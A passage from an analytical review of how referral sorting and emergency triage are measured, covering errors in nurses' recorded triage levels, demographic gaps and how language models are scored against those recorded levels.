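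Disease counts are less useful as benchmarks. *Multimorbidity of chronic diseases and health care utilization in general practice* (van Oostrom, Picavet and colleagues, 2014) examined how the number of chronic diseases relates to specialist referral rates among Dutch people aged 55 or over. These rates describe what doctors did, so if doctors refer patients with five diseases too readily, a model that learns from the rates will do the same.

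None of these instruments specifies a deadline or a test. The woman with the headache may have no other disease, a good income and a supportive family, in which case she would score near zero on every instrument. The man on dialysis would score high on most, but he already has kidney specialists, and his sprained wrist doesn't call for another referral. Complexity matters more once someone has decided to refer. The patient with asthma, for instance, will need an interpreter at her appointment.

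### AI systems that sort referrals

Studies of AI referral sorting are no longer rare, but most test only one of the four decisions, and few follow real patients. One of the more informative studies comes from Brazil, where gatekeepers read referrals from primary care and either authorise an appointment or ask for more information. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) developed a model to make the same choice. They used referrals from 2016 to 2019 to five specialties, including rheumatology and urology, with a consensus between two physicians as the reference standard, and scored the model on a separate set of referrals.

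JUCM, an urgent care journal, gives the results: an accuracy of 71.6%, a sensitivity of 54.2% and a specificity of 80.1%. A positive answer here means "authorise". The three figures together imply that the physicians would have authorised about 33% of the referrals, so for every 1,000 the results look roughly like this:

| | Model authorised | Model asked for more information |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians would authorise (330) | 180 | 150 |
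| Physicians wanted more information (670) | 130 | 540 |

A program that always asked for more information would have scored 67%, not far below the model's score. The physicians would have held back about 130 of the 310 referrals the model authorised.

The model outperformed the human gatekeepers by nearly 20%, mainly because its specificity was higher, although it also turned down more referrals that deserved authorisation. According to JUCM, a person reviews these referrals again, so the mistake does not amount to a missed diagnosis. It can still cause a delay, and how much that matters depends on the patient's urgency, which a choice between "authorise" and "more information" doesn't express. If the letter about the woman with the headache has too little detail, "more information" could be correct under this reference standard but dangerous for her.

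In practice, the alternative to the model is often no review at all. According to the registration of Hospital de Clinicas de Porto Alegre's randomised trial, *Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, the state of Rio Grande do Sul received over 79,000 referrals a month in 2023 and authorised nearly 70% of them automatically because it lacked staff. Automatic authorisation would let through all 670 inadequate referrals in the table, compared with 130 for the model. That is a strong argument for trying the model despite its modest accuracy. The trial, which began in November 2025 and is due to enrol 934 participants, is a better test than another comparison with the physicians' consensus.

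Other studies have tested whether language models can judge how soon a patient should be seen. Paris, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?*, had five models assign an urgency to 100 invented referrals for problems of the eyelids, tear ducts and eye sockets, with expert triage as the reference standard. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, compared 23 models on 20 scenarios that one rheumatologist had written and four rheumatologists triaged independently. The four separate answers show how far specialists disagree, which is useful because Roberts describes human triage as only moderately accurate and reproducible. With 20 scenarios, each one is worth five percentage points, so one model's lead of one or two cases over another may be luck.

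It is also hard to establish which specialist is the correct choice. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* used hospital records that did not say which specialist each patient should see. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, named the most likely specialist for each of the patient's diagnoses, and four clinicians checked a subset. Working back from the diagnosis is reasonable, since it is more reliable than a first impression. But where the clinicians did not check, a model could gain points by choosing specialists the way Claude does. A family doctor also has to choose a specialist before anyone has made the diagnosis, and sometimes the specialist's job is to establish that there is no diagnosis to make.

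Testing systems on real referral letters doesn't necessarily show whether they can prioritise patients. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* (Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on 3,831 anonymised Portuguese referrals, far more cases than the studies of invented cases used. The systems had to assign each referral to one of 16 symptom categories. That could help a clinic organise its incoming letters, but a system could sort every letter correctly without deciding who should be seen first.

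The studies' tasks and answer keys differ too much for their accuracy figures to be ranked together. *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, a planned systematic review, is meant to interpret each result in light of the study's own reference standard, clinical pathway and level of urgency, and to look for undertriage, overtriage and harm to patients.

Evidence about harm will have to come from live care, but Basu (2026) notes that such evidence remains scarce and the existing trials narrow. Basu was commenting on one of the exceptions, a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care. On eConsults, Wu and colleagues note that language models do nearly as well as people on structured clinical tasks, but still need to be evaluated on the questions doctors actually send to specialists, which often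 go beyond standard guidelines. Specialists are also most likely to disagree with each other on those questions.

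## How often recorded triage levels turn out wrong

Emergency departments record a triage level for nearly every patient, as well as the tests, drugs and procedures the patient goes on to receive. Researchers can therefore compare the triage level with the care given for millions of visits without asking anyone to reread the cases. The largest such comparison covers 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to the 21 emergency departments of Kaiser Permanente Northern California. Sax and colleagues estimate that nurses there, using version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), assigned the wrong level in 32.2% of visits.

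The figure is about 8% if it includes only the errors that the team calls meaningful. To get either number, the team had to decide which later events would show that an earlier triage level was wrong.

### How treatment becomes a triage label

Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses wrote the rules and revised them over several rounds. They sorted treatments into four levels. Level 1 covers lifesaving steps taken within an hour of arrival, such as putting the patient on a ventilator, giving a transfusion or one of the most critical drugs, or moving the patient to intensive care, an operating theatre or a catheterisation laboratory (where cardiologists open blocked heart arteries). Level 2 includes many of the same steps taken later, plus a second group of drugs. Levels 3 and 4 cover less critical treatments.

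A program then finds the most critical intervention in each visit, counts the types of resource the patient used, and compares both with the nurse's triage level:

| Nurse's level | Undertriaged if the patient had | Overtriaged if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not possible) | fewer than two resources and no level 1 or 2 intervention |
| 2 | a level 1 intervention | fewer than two resources |
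| 3 | a level 1 or 2 intervention | fewer than two resources |
| 4 | two or more resources, any intervention, or a hospital admission | no resources |
| 5 | any resource, intervention or admission | (not possible) |

The program counts the same resources as the ESI, except for specialist consultations and simple procedures such as stitching, which Kaiser's records did not consistently include. If the man on dialysis needed stitches as well as an X-ray, level 3 would be correct, but the program would count only the X-ray and mark him as overtriaged.

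The clinicians read more than 400 records while refining the program, then tested it on 200 randomly chosen records. Two of them read each record without seeing the program's answer, and they agreed with the program 96% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the readers had helped write the rules, so their agreement mostly shows that the program applies the rules as intended. Undertriage is also rare enough that 200 random records would include only about seven cases, and a program that missed all seven could still have scored 96%.

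A later check provides better evidence on undertriage but raises doubts about overtriage. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, applied the program to patients with a brain haemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack. Two physicians reviewed 50 of the records and agreed with more than 95% of the "undertriaged" and "correct" labels, but with fewer than half of the "overtriaged" ones. Some heart attack patients had been diagnosed in the ambulance and passed through the department too quickly to be treated there, so the program marked them as overtriaged even though the nurse had rightly put them at level 1. The problem can't be as common among ordinary patients. About 58 of the 200 records in the first test would have carried an overtriage label, and if half of those labels had been wrong, agreement would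 have been well below 96%.

### Mostly overtriage

The program classified 28.9% of visits as overtriaged and 3.3% as undertriaged. Nurses had put 61.4% of patients at level 3 and almost all the rest at level 2 or 4. In Kaiser Permanente's *Widely used triage method overestimates severity of a quarter of emergency department*, Sax suggests that a five-level system "may not really be that useful" when nurses hardly use the top and bottom levels.

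Many of the errors are small, such as assigning level 4 to a patient who turned out not to need an X-ray. Sax and colleagues therefore define meaningful undertriage, which mainly covers patients at level 3 or 4 who had a level 1 or 2 intervention. They found 57,794 such visits, or 1.1% of the total. Another 7.0% of visits were meaningful overtriage, which covers patients at level 2 or 3 who went home without using any resources.

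Undertriage is rare partly because critical illness is rare. Among patients who had a level 1 or 2 intervention, nurses had put only 65.9% at triage level 1 or 2. The rest included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients at level 3 whose septic shock required a ventilator and drugs to raise their blood pressure. Of the roughly 28,000 patients who had a level 1 intervention, nurses had put 39.1% at level 1, 46.8% at level 2 and 14.1% (4,014 people) at levels 3 to 5. The patients at levels 3 to 5 are the most worrying group, since a patient at level 2 is still near the front of the queue.

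### What the nurse could not have known

These labels compare the nurse with someone who knew in advance what care each patient would receive, so even a perfect nurse would score below 100%.

Suppose a man arrives with chest pain and stable vital signs, and the nurse puts him at level 2, as the ESI handbook recommends. If he reaches the catheterisation laboratory after 55 minutes, the program counts this as a level 1 intervention and marks him as undertriaged, but if he gets there after 65 minutes, it counts level 2 as correct. A hospital that speeds up its heart attack care will therefore seem to have worse triage. The effect shows in the 2025 study, where the program marked 2,175 patients as undertriaged although nurses had put only 1,236 at level 3 or lower, so at least 939 of the supposed errors were patients at level 2.

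Patients can also get worse while they wait. Among level 3 patients whom the program marked as undertriaged, 24,181 had received a drug from the second group, half of them concentrated dextrose, which raises blood sugar. Just over half of those given dextrose took insulin or a sulfonylurea, another diabetes drug that can lower blood sugar too far. Some may have arrived with low blood sugar that the nurse missed. Others may have taken their usual insulin and then waited for hours without food. Sax and colleagues sensibly suggest that these patients might have got a meal or a glucose check sooner at level 2, but that doesn't mean the nurse misjudged how ill they were on arrival.

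The resource count depends on the doctor as well as the patient. Sax and colleagues cite research in which emergency physicians differed twofold in how many resources they used and how many patients they admitted. A level 3 for a patient with back pain is correct if the doctor orders a blood test and a scan, but counts as overtriage if the doctor orders neither. Undertriage rates varied threefold between the 21 departments and overtriage rates 2.5-fold, and the labels alone can't show how much of that variation came from the nurses.

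A triage level can also lead to the care that seems to confirm it. A patient with mild stomach pain might get blood tests and a drip in the main department if the nurse assigns level 3, but only an examination in a side room for minor cases if the nurse assigns level 4 or 5. The program would then mark levels 3 and 5 as correct, but not level 4, which requires one resource. The same problem can hide dangerous mistakes. If a nurse assigns level 4 to a patient with a torn aorta, and the doctor orders one X-ray and sends him home, where he dies, the program marks the triage as correct because it counts only what happened in the department. Patients who gave up waiting and left aren't in the data.

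The labels don't account for pain or distress either. Under the ESI, a nurse can assign level 2 for severe pain, but if the patient needs only tablets and one scan, the program marks the patient as overtriaged. In the 200 records, the clinicians' remaining disagreements with the program came partly from pain, long consultations and social problems, which are hard to extract from records.

The rules also count both level 2 and level 3 as correct if a patient used two or more resources and had no level 1 or 2 intervention. A woman with a fever during chemotherapy belongs at level 2, but a nurse who assigns her to level 3 can still be marked correct if the patient needs only blood tests and fluids. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that only about 11% of patients at levels 1 and 2 had a level 1 or 2 intervention. For most of the others, the program can't check whether the nurse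 was right to consider them high-risk. Levels 2 and 3 account for 79% of visits, so the 67.8% of levels marked correct is not good evidence that nurses recognise high-risk patients well.

In a Brazilian study of 96,071 adult visits, Hinson and colleagues used a different reference standard, the ESI level that a physician assigned afterwards. By that standard, about a fifth of patients were mistriaged. The physicians moved 18.4% of patients at levels 4 and 5 to a more urgent group, but only 8.7% of those at levels 1 and 2 to a less urgent one. These percentages imply that undertriage was about as common as overtriage, whereas in the Kaiser data overtriage was almost nine times as common. The nurses and patients also differed between the studies, but a physician rating urgency has no reason to lower a patient's level just because a doctor ordered only one test.

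### Differences by race, sex, age and comorbidity

Sax and colleagues' counts give these rates:

| Adults | Undertriaged | Overtriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 3.1% | 26.0% |
| Men | 3.7% | 29.7% |
| Women | 3.0% | 28.3% |
| High comorbidity score | 4.4% | 14.0% |
| Low comorbidity score | 3.0% | 32.0% |

After adjustment for vital signs, comorbidity, hospital and other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage. For Black men compared with White women, these risks were 41.0% and 9.9% higher.

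The overtriage gap might come from doctors rather than nurses. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient arrive with the same pain and the nurse puts both at level 3. If the doctor orders a blood test and a scan for the White patient but only the blood test for the Black patient, the program marks only the Black patient as overtriaged. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026) warn that biased care could create such mismatches in their data.

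This explanation does not account for the undertriage gap. If doctors gave Black patients too few critical treatments, the program would find less undertriage among them, but it found more. The undertriage gap is therefore better evidence of a problem at triage. A more direct test would compare how often nurses recognised the danger in each group, using only patients who needed a critical intervention.

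The same test would help with comorbidity. Patients with high comorbidity scores had a 22.4% higher adjusted risk of undertriage, and those who had recently been in intensive care had a 36.7% higher risk. Nurses may overlook existing illnesses that make a new complaint more dangerous. But these patients also need critical treatment more often, so nurses have more chances to undertriage them.

Patients aged 80 or over had a 34% lower adjusted risk of undertriage than those under 30, but this is weak evidence that nurses judge the oldest patients best, because Sax and colleagues compared undertriaged patients only with correctly triaged ones. On that basis, the unadjusted rates are 3.6% for the oldest group and 5.6% for the youngest. As shares of all visits, they are almost the same, at 3.0% and 3.3%. Older patients usually have several tests, so the program rarely marks them as overtriaged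 and counts more of them as correctly triaged.

*Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) used a different outcome, death in hospital or intensive care within 24 hours, and found a clear disadvantage for older patients. In 418,025 stays at one US hospital, patients aged 80 or over had 1.96 times the risk of patients aged 18 to 64 at the same ESI levels. The AUROC was also lower for the older group, at 0.754 compared with 0.818.

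### Children

In *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), the Kaiser team applied similar rules to 1,016,816 children's visits. The rules classified 34.1% of the visits as correctly triaged, 58.5% as overtriaged and 7.4% as undertriaged.

The missing procedures probably matter more for children, though nurses may well also be more cautious with a feverish toddler who can't describe what is wrong. If a four-year-old needs only stitches in her chin, the ESI's rules put her at level 4 because she needs one resource. The program counts no resources, so it marks her as overtriaged. According to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?*, an editorial published with the study warned that omitting procedures may bias the results toward overtriage, and noted that the researchers had also left out pain.

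SGEM's *Are ESI Levels Accurate for Triage of Pediatric Patients?* (2025), an episode of a podcast that appraises emergency medicine research, accepts that triage of children is often inaccurate but doubts the reported rate. It points out that another panel might have chosen different rules, and that a child placed at level 4 instead of level 5 has probably come to no harm. The undertriage rate also differs between analyses. Kaiser Permanente's *Current emergency room methods often overtriage children* describes a later analysis of the same hospitals and years that put it at 4.3% instead of 7.4%. The later analysis probably defined undertriage more narrowly, since the overtriage rate is still 58.5%.

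MDedge reports that the adjusted risk of undertriage was 5% higher for Black children than for White children, a smaller gap than among adults. The risk was 10% higher for Asian children and 4% higher for Hispanic children, while Asian and Hispanic adults had almost the same risk as White adults. Children with other illnesses had an 11% to 20% higher risk.

### Children's behavioural health visits

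Hoffmann and colleagues studied visits to 15 US emergency departments between 2021 and 2023 by children aged 5 to 17 with mental or behavioural health symptoms. Of the 74,564 visits they could classify, 57.1% counted as overtriaged, 8.5% as undertriaged and 34.4% as appropriate.

Their rules rely more on what a nurse could observe. A child belongs at level 2 if the first vital signs are dangerous, the pain score is 7 or more, the child isn't fully alert, or the child later needs an emergency drug. But the ESI handbook also puts patients at level 2 if they are a danger to themselves or others, which the data didn't record. Nurses had put 83.5% of these children at level 2, many of them presumably for that reason. The researchers acknowledge that some of the overtriage labels may therefore be wrong.

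A suicidal 15-year-old girl might have normal vital signs and no pain, and receive a blood test, a heart tracing and a psychiatric consultation. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rules, she would be overtriaged at level 2 and correctly triaged at level 3. The Kaiser rules for children treat suicidality as a level 2 event, so under them she would be correctly triaged at level 2 and undertriaged at level 3. The two studies report almost the same overtriage rate, even though their rules classify this girl differently. The Kaiser classification is closer to the handbook.

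Unadjusted undertriage rates were nearly equal for Hispanic, Black and White children, at 8.1%, 8.3% and 8.5% respectively. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children. Comparing similar children at the same hospital, as the adjustment does, is reasonable, but it makes the racial gap depend on the model. The difference by language is visible without adjustment, with 10.4% of visits by children who preferred Spanish undertriaged, compared with 8.3% for English.

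### Delays and deaths

If undertriage matters, undertriaged patients should wait longer for care. The 2025 study tested this in 5,929 patients with three conditions that need fast treatment. These are the adjusted times in minutes for two of them:

| | Correctly triaged | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|
| Brain haemorrhage: scan ordered | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Brain haemorrhage: blood pressure drug ordered | 85.0 | 118.3 |
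| Torn aorta: scan ordered | 37.2 | 46.1 |
| Torn aorta: beta blocker ordered | 30.7 | 48.3 |
| Torn aorta: total stay in the department | 295 | 359 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the two drug delays.) For major heart attacks, the times to a heart tracing and to a blood test each differed by less than a minute between triage levels. Nurses in these departments follow a protocol for rapid heart tracings, and the typical patient had one ordered within five minutes, whatever the triage level. Where such a protocol exists, a wrong triage level may do little harm.

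Triage may not have caused all of the delays for the other two conditions. About half of the patients with a torn aorta did not report chest pain, and more than half of those with a brain haemorrhage did not report a headache. Unusual symptoms can mislead the doctor as well as the nurse, and the doctor would then have been slow to order the scan at any triage level. Sax and colleagues adjusted for whether patients had the typical symptom, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

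Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, found that across all conditions, undertriaged high-acuity adults waited an average of only 8 minutes longer for care than those whom nurses had triaged correctly. Kaiser Permanente reports no increase in deaths associated with undertriage. This is reassuring, but undertriage could still have caused some harm. The undertriaged patients probably looked less ill on arrival, and if some were less ill, the group should have had a lower death rate than the correctly triaged patients, not an equal one.

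Overtriaged low-acuity adults waited 3 minutes longer for care than correctly triaged ones and spent 42 minutes longer in the department. For children, the stay was 36 minutes longer. A higher triage level may have kept these patients in the busier main department, or their symptoms may have taken longer to assess.

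## Scoring AI against recorded triage levels

Most tests of AI triage use the recorded level as the reference standard. Researchers give a model the information available when each past emergency patient arrived, ask it for a triage level and count how often its answer matches the record. The method works for tens of thousands of patients at once, but the scores depend on the accuracy of the records, and Sax and colleagues estimated that 32.2% of recorded levels were wrong.

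### Three ways to count a match

Exact match is the share of patients for whom the model gives the recorded level. It treats every error alike, whether the model puts a level 1 patient at level 2 or at level 5.

A more lenient measure also accepts an answer one level more urgent than the record, except at level 1, the most urgent, where only an exact match counts. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* uses it because clinicians' judgements vary and undertriage is the more dangerous error. The choice of measure can change which system scores higher. On 2,000 emergency cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the recorded level in 64.4%, and a version of the model that could also search medical abstracts matched it in 65.8%. On the lenient measure, the model without search scored higher, at 82.4% against 77.2%.

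The third measure is quadratic weighted kappa, the version of kappa that squares the distance between two levels. A one-level error costs 1, a two-level error 4 and a four-level error 16:

kappa = 1 − (average cost of the model's answers) / (average cost after shuffling those answers at random among the patients)

Suppose nurses put 20 of 100 patients at level 2, 60 at level 3 and 20 at level 4. Three invented tools would score as follows:

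| Tool | Exact match | Exact or one level more urgent | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers level 3 for everyone | 60% | 80% | 0 |
| Rates everyone one level too urgent | 0% | 100% | 0.44 |
| Matches the nurse, except that it puts half the level 2 patients at level 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |

The first tool gives no information about any patient, yet it scores 60% on exact match. The second never assigns the same level as the nurse but orders the queue exactly as the nurse does. The third has the best kappa and the best exact match, but it is the only one that sends half of the most urgent patients to the back of the queue. To distinguish such tools, a reader needs at least two of these measures and a count of the errors on urgent patients.

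### Ten thousand pairs of patients

An influential early study, *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (Williams, Zack and colleagues, 2024), tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could compare patients rather than assign triage levels. The researchers drew 10,000 pairs of visits from the records of the University of California, San Francisco. The patients in each pair had different levels on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), and the researchers asked GPT-4 which patient was more acute. It chose the patient with the more urgent recorded level in 8,940 pairs, or 89%.

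These pairs were easier than the ones a nurse usually faces. The researchers took 1,000 pairs for each of the ten combinations of levels, so level 1 against level 5 came up as often as level 2 against level 3. GPT-4 got almost all of the level 1 and 5 pairs right, but only 75% of the level 2 and 3 pairs. When the researchers weighted the results by how common each combination was at the hospital, accuracy fell to 83%. They also left out pairs of patients at the same level, which are common in a waiting room where most people are at level 3.

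*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) raises the more serious objection that GPT-4 read the history sections of the emergency physician's first note, which had not been written at the time of triage. A physician who already suspects a heart attack asks whether the pain spreads to the arm and writes down the answer, so the history can contain part of the physician's conclusion. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may hold information the triage nurse lacked.

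A resident physician also judged 500 of the pairs from the same text. The resident got 86% right and GPT-4 got 88%. This is a fair comparison of how well each reads a physician's note, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would do with three lines written at a triage desk.

### A German and a Greek hospital

Later studies mostly use the triage levels recorded by staff as the benchmark. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* reports published kappas between language models and human raters ranging from 0.125 to 0.899, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two large studies from 2026 help explain this spread because each compared many models on the same patients.

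In *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared the models' ESI levels with those of specialised nurses for all 16,107 adults who walked into an academic emergency department in Germany between October 2023 and February 2024. Kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The highest value came from a prompt that took the model through the triage algorithm step by step. No other approach passed 0.60, the usual threshold for "substantial" agreement. The researchers conclude that this kind of prompting matters more than a model's design or size.

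The models also assigned each patient to the emergency department or an urgent care practice, and none had a kappa above 0.30 on this task. The choice probably depends on local arrangements, such as what the practice can treat and when it is open, which a model can't infer from a patient's complaint and pulse. But for a patient with a sprained wrist, this choice may matter more than the one between triage levels 4 and 5.

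When the researchers repeated cases, the models' answers varied substantially in 23% of cases, so a nurse who asked twice could get conflicting advice. Most models were also overconfident. The average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it matched the nurse ranged from 10 to 36 percentage points.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested seven models on 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, where 25 emergency physicians had assigned the levels. All the models received the same prompt, with the patient's age, symptoms and any vital signs on record:

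| Model | Quadratic weighted kappa | Exact match | Average number of levels more urgent than the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

(The paper's abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 the same kappa as DeepSeek, but the detailed results don't support this.)

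DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 have almost the same kappa, although DeepSeek matched the physicians far more often. GPT-5 Instant has the lowest kappa and ranks fourth on exact match, but it has the smallest average difference from the physicians. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so a small difference can hide errors that affect patients. In a related task, deciding who needed admission, GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom the physicians admitted.

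Nedos and colleagues excluded answers that were not in the required format, which removed 9.6% of DeepSeek's answers and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A nurse who gets an unusable answer still has to triage the patient, so these answers could also be counted as failures. DeepSeek's exact match would then fall from 59.4% to 53.7%, though it would still lead.

The models also assigned each patient to one of 15 destinations in the hospital. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the physicians' choice for 67.1% of patients and did particularly well with eye complaints and children. It did badly with the shock room and the fast track, where placement depends on how ill a patient is rather than on which organ is affected. The researchers suspect that gaps in the recorded vital signs made these placements harder.

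### The Duke study

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote et al., 2026) presents SAFE-Triage, a set of tests from Duke University for triage tools that talk directly to patients. One test compares the levels assigned by two tools with those that nurses recorded for 10,030 patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. In the first tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 assigns the ESI level. In the second, a statistical model assigns it from age, sex, two chronic diseases, the complaint and a list of symptoms, and a language model writes only the text.

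The last column of this table shows what a program would score if it answered "level 2" for every patient, calculated from the study's counts of recorded levels:

| | GPT-5.2 tool | Statistical tool | Always level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 57.5% | 42.8% | 48.6% |
| Exact or one level more urgent | 86.1% | 67.2% | 87.8% |
| Undertriage | 13.1% | 29.8% | 11.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 27.4% | 39.6% |
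| Level 1 patients placed too low | 67.1% | 85.1% | 100% |
| Level 1 patients placed two or more levels too low | 1.9% | 45.1% | 0% |

The GPT-5.2 tool is clearly better than the statistical one. The gap may be slightly larger than measured, because the researchers had fitted the statistical model to the same 10,030 patients used in the comparison. When they held back a fifth of the patients from the fitting, the model matched the recorded triage level exactly for 39.6% of that fifth.

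But a program that ignores the patient beats the GPT-5.2 tool on the lenient measure and on undertriage. This is possible because the sample contains only patients the hospital admitted. Nurses had put 88% of them at level 2 or 3, and only 43 of the 10,030 at level 4 or 5. The sample therefore can't show whether either tool would recognise someone who can safely stay at home, which is a large part of a patient-facing tool's purpose. Heerschap and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

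The GPT-5.2 tool gave a less urgent level to about 795 of the 1,185 patients whom nurses had put at level 1. It put most of them at level 2, near the front of the queue. Some of these misses were probably unavoidable, because neither tool received vital signs, whereas the nurses had measured them and could see the patients. Still, vital signs may not change the overall score much. In *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support*, which also used MIMIC-IV, adding them raised exact match by only 1.3 to 3.3 percentage points. They could matter a great deal, though, for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

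Both tools also performed poorly on patients with acute neurological complaints, such as slurred speech or weakness on one side. The GPT-5.2 tool undertriaged 26.3% of them, twice its overall rate, and the statistical tool undertriaged 58.3%.

A tool's exact match with recorded triage levels can improve while its undertriage gets worse. In a side experiment, Heerschap and colleagues replaced each patient's own description of the complaint with a standard code from primary care. The GPT-5.2 tool's exact match rose from 57.5% to 60.1%, but its undertriage rate more than doubled, from 13.1% to 27.6%. A developer tuning the tool only for exact match would have kept the change. The researchers kept the original descriptions because they considered the codes too coarse for emergency complaints.

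### What wrong labels do to the score

Suppose nurses recorded the right level for 700 of 1,000 patients. Scored against those records, a system that triaged every patient correctly would get 70%, while a system that copied the nurses' levels would get 100% despite being wrong about 300 patients.

Real systems make mistakes of their own. Let a be the system's accuracy, q the accuracy of the labels, and c the chance that two wrong answers about the same patient coincide. If the system and the nurse make their errors independently,

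expected agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)c

The first term covers patients for whom the system and the record are both right, and the second covers those for whom both give the same wrong level. With a = 0.9, q = 0.7 and c = 0.5, both are right for 630 of the 1,000 patients. Both are wrong for 30, and they give the same wrong level to 15 of those. The system therefore agrees with the record for 645 patients and scores 64.5%, although it is right for 90% of patients.

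A second system, trained on the hospital's records, might repeat the nurse's level for 90% of patients, whether or not the nurse was right. It would be right for 630 of those 900. The nurse was also right for 70 of the other 100, and because the system gave those 100 a different level, it could be right for at most 30 of them. It would therefore score 90% but be right for at most 660 patients, and a hospital that chose between the two systems by their agreement with the nurse would choose the less accurate one.

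Label errors also make systems look closer in accuracy than they are. With the same q and c, a system with 80% accuracy scores 59.0%, only 5.5 points below the system with 90% accuracy.

Reversing the formula to get a system's true accuracy from its score would work only if its errors were independent of the nurse's, which is unlikely. A patient with a torn aorta and no chest pain, for example, can mislead both. If all 100 of the system's errors fell among the 300 patients whom the nurse had also misjudged, and the system chose the same wrong level as the nurse for half of those 100, agreement would be 75% instead of 64.5%, even though the system's accuracy would be unchanged.

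The direction of the label errors also affects the score. Suppose 250 of the 300 wrong levels were too urgent and 50 were not urgent enough. A perfect system would then seem to undertriage 250 patients, a rate of 25%. Some of the undertriage in the Duke study may come from such label errors, particularly where a tool was only one level below the nurse. Label errors can also distort measured overconfidence, because a perfect system that was always certain would seem overconfident by 30 percentage points.

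Lee and colleagues provide some evidence from real data. They tested the same methods on practice cases from the ESI handbook, on Korean records that experts had relabelled by consensus, and on MIMIC-IV records with the nurse's original level. These are the quadratic weighted kappas for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

| Prompt | Handbook cases | Korean records, expert consensus | Boston records, nurse's level |
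|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning with detailed guidelines | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| 40 similar past cases as examples | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Reasoning with guidelines made almost no difference on the first two sets but sharply reduced agreement with the nurses in the Boston records. Lee and colleagues suggest that errors in the nurses' levels may be the reason, since a model that applies the rules correctly will disagree with a nurse who did not. This is plausible but unproven. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, notes that the Boston records also contain less clinical information than the other two sets, which could have impaired the reasoning.

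Showing the model similar past cases worked best on both sets of hospital records. Those cases were labeled with nurses' triage levels in the Boston data and experts' levels in the Korean data. With the Boston data, the model could therefore pick up the nurses' habits, including the bad ones. The method seems to teach a model the standard of whoever assigned the levels, which is an advantage only if that standard is good.

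In the German study, by contrast, the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning produced the closest agreement with the nurses. Those nurses recorded their decisions in structured triage software, which may have kept their triage levels closer to the written rules than the levels recorded in Boston.

Some researchers replace the recorded level with physicians' judgement, as the AcuityBench benchmark does. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, did this for 657 visits to a hospital in Lille, France. Three senior emergency physicians read transcripts of the triage interviews without seeing the nurse's level and agreed on a level for each patient. The paper reports that the nurses' levels matched this consensus only 30.3% of the time. A model that agreed perfectly with the physicians would therefore have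 scored only 30.3% against the recorded levels.

The Lille figures should be read with caution because only 0.9% of the hospital's visits in those seven months had the recordings and data the study required, and fewer than ten volunteer nurses made the recordings. The best of the team's own models matched the consensus in 90.0% of cases, but that result is doubtful because the paper also reports perfect accuracy on the training cases and only about 50% on new ones.

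### What agreement can still show

Agreement with recorded triage levels is still useful because a department plans its staffing, rooms and waiting-time targets around the levels its nurses assign. In the Greek study, Grok rated patients an average of 0.74 of a level more urgent than the physicians did. A hospital that used Grok's ratings would have far more people in the urgent queue, and its manager would need to know that whether Grok or the physicians were right.

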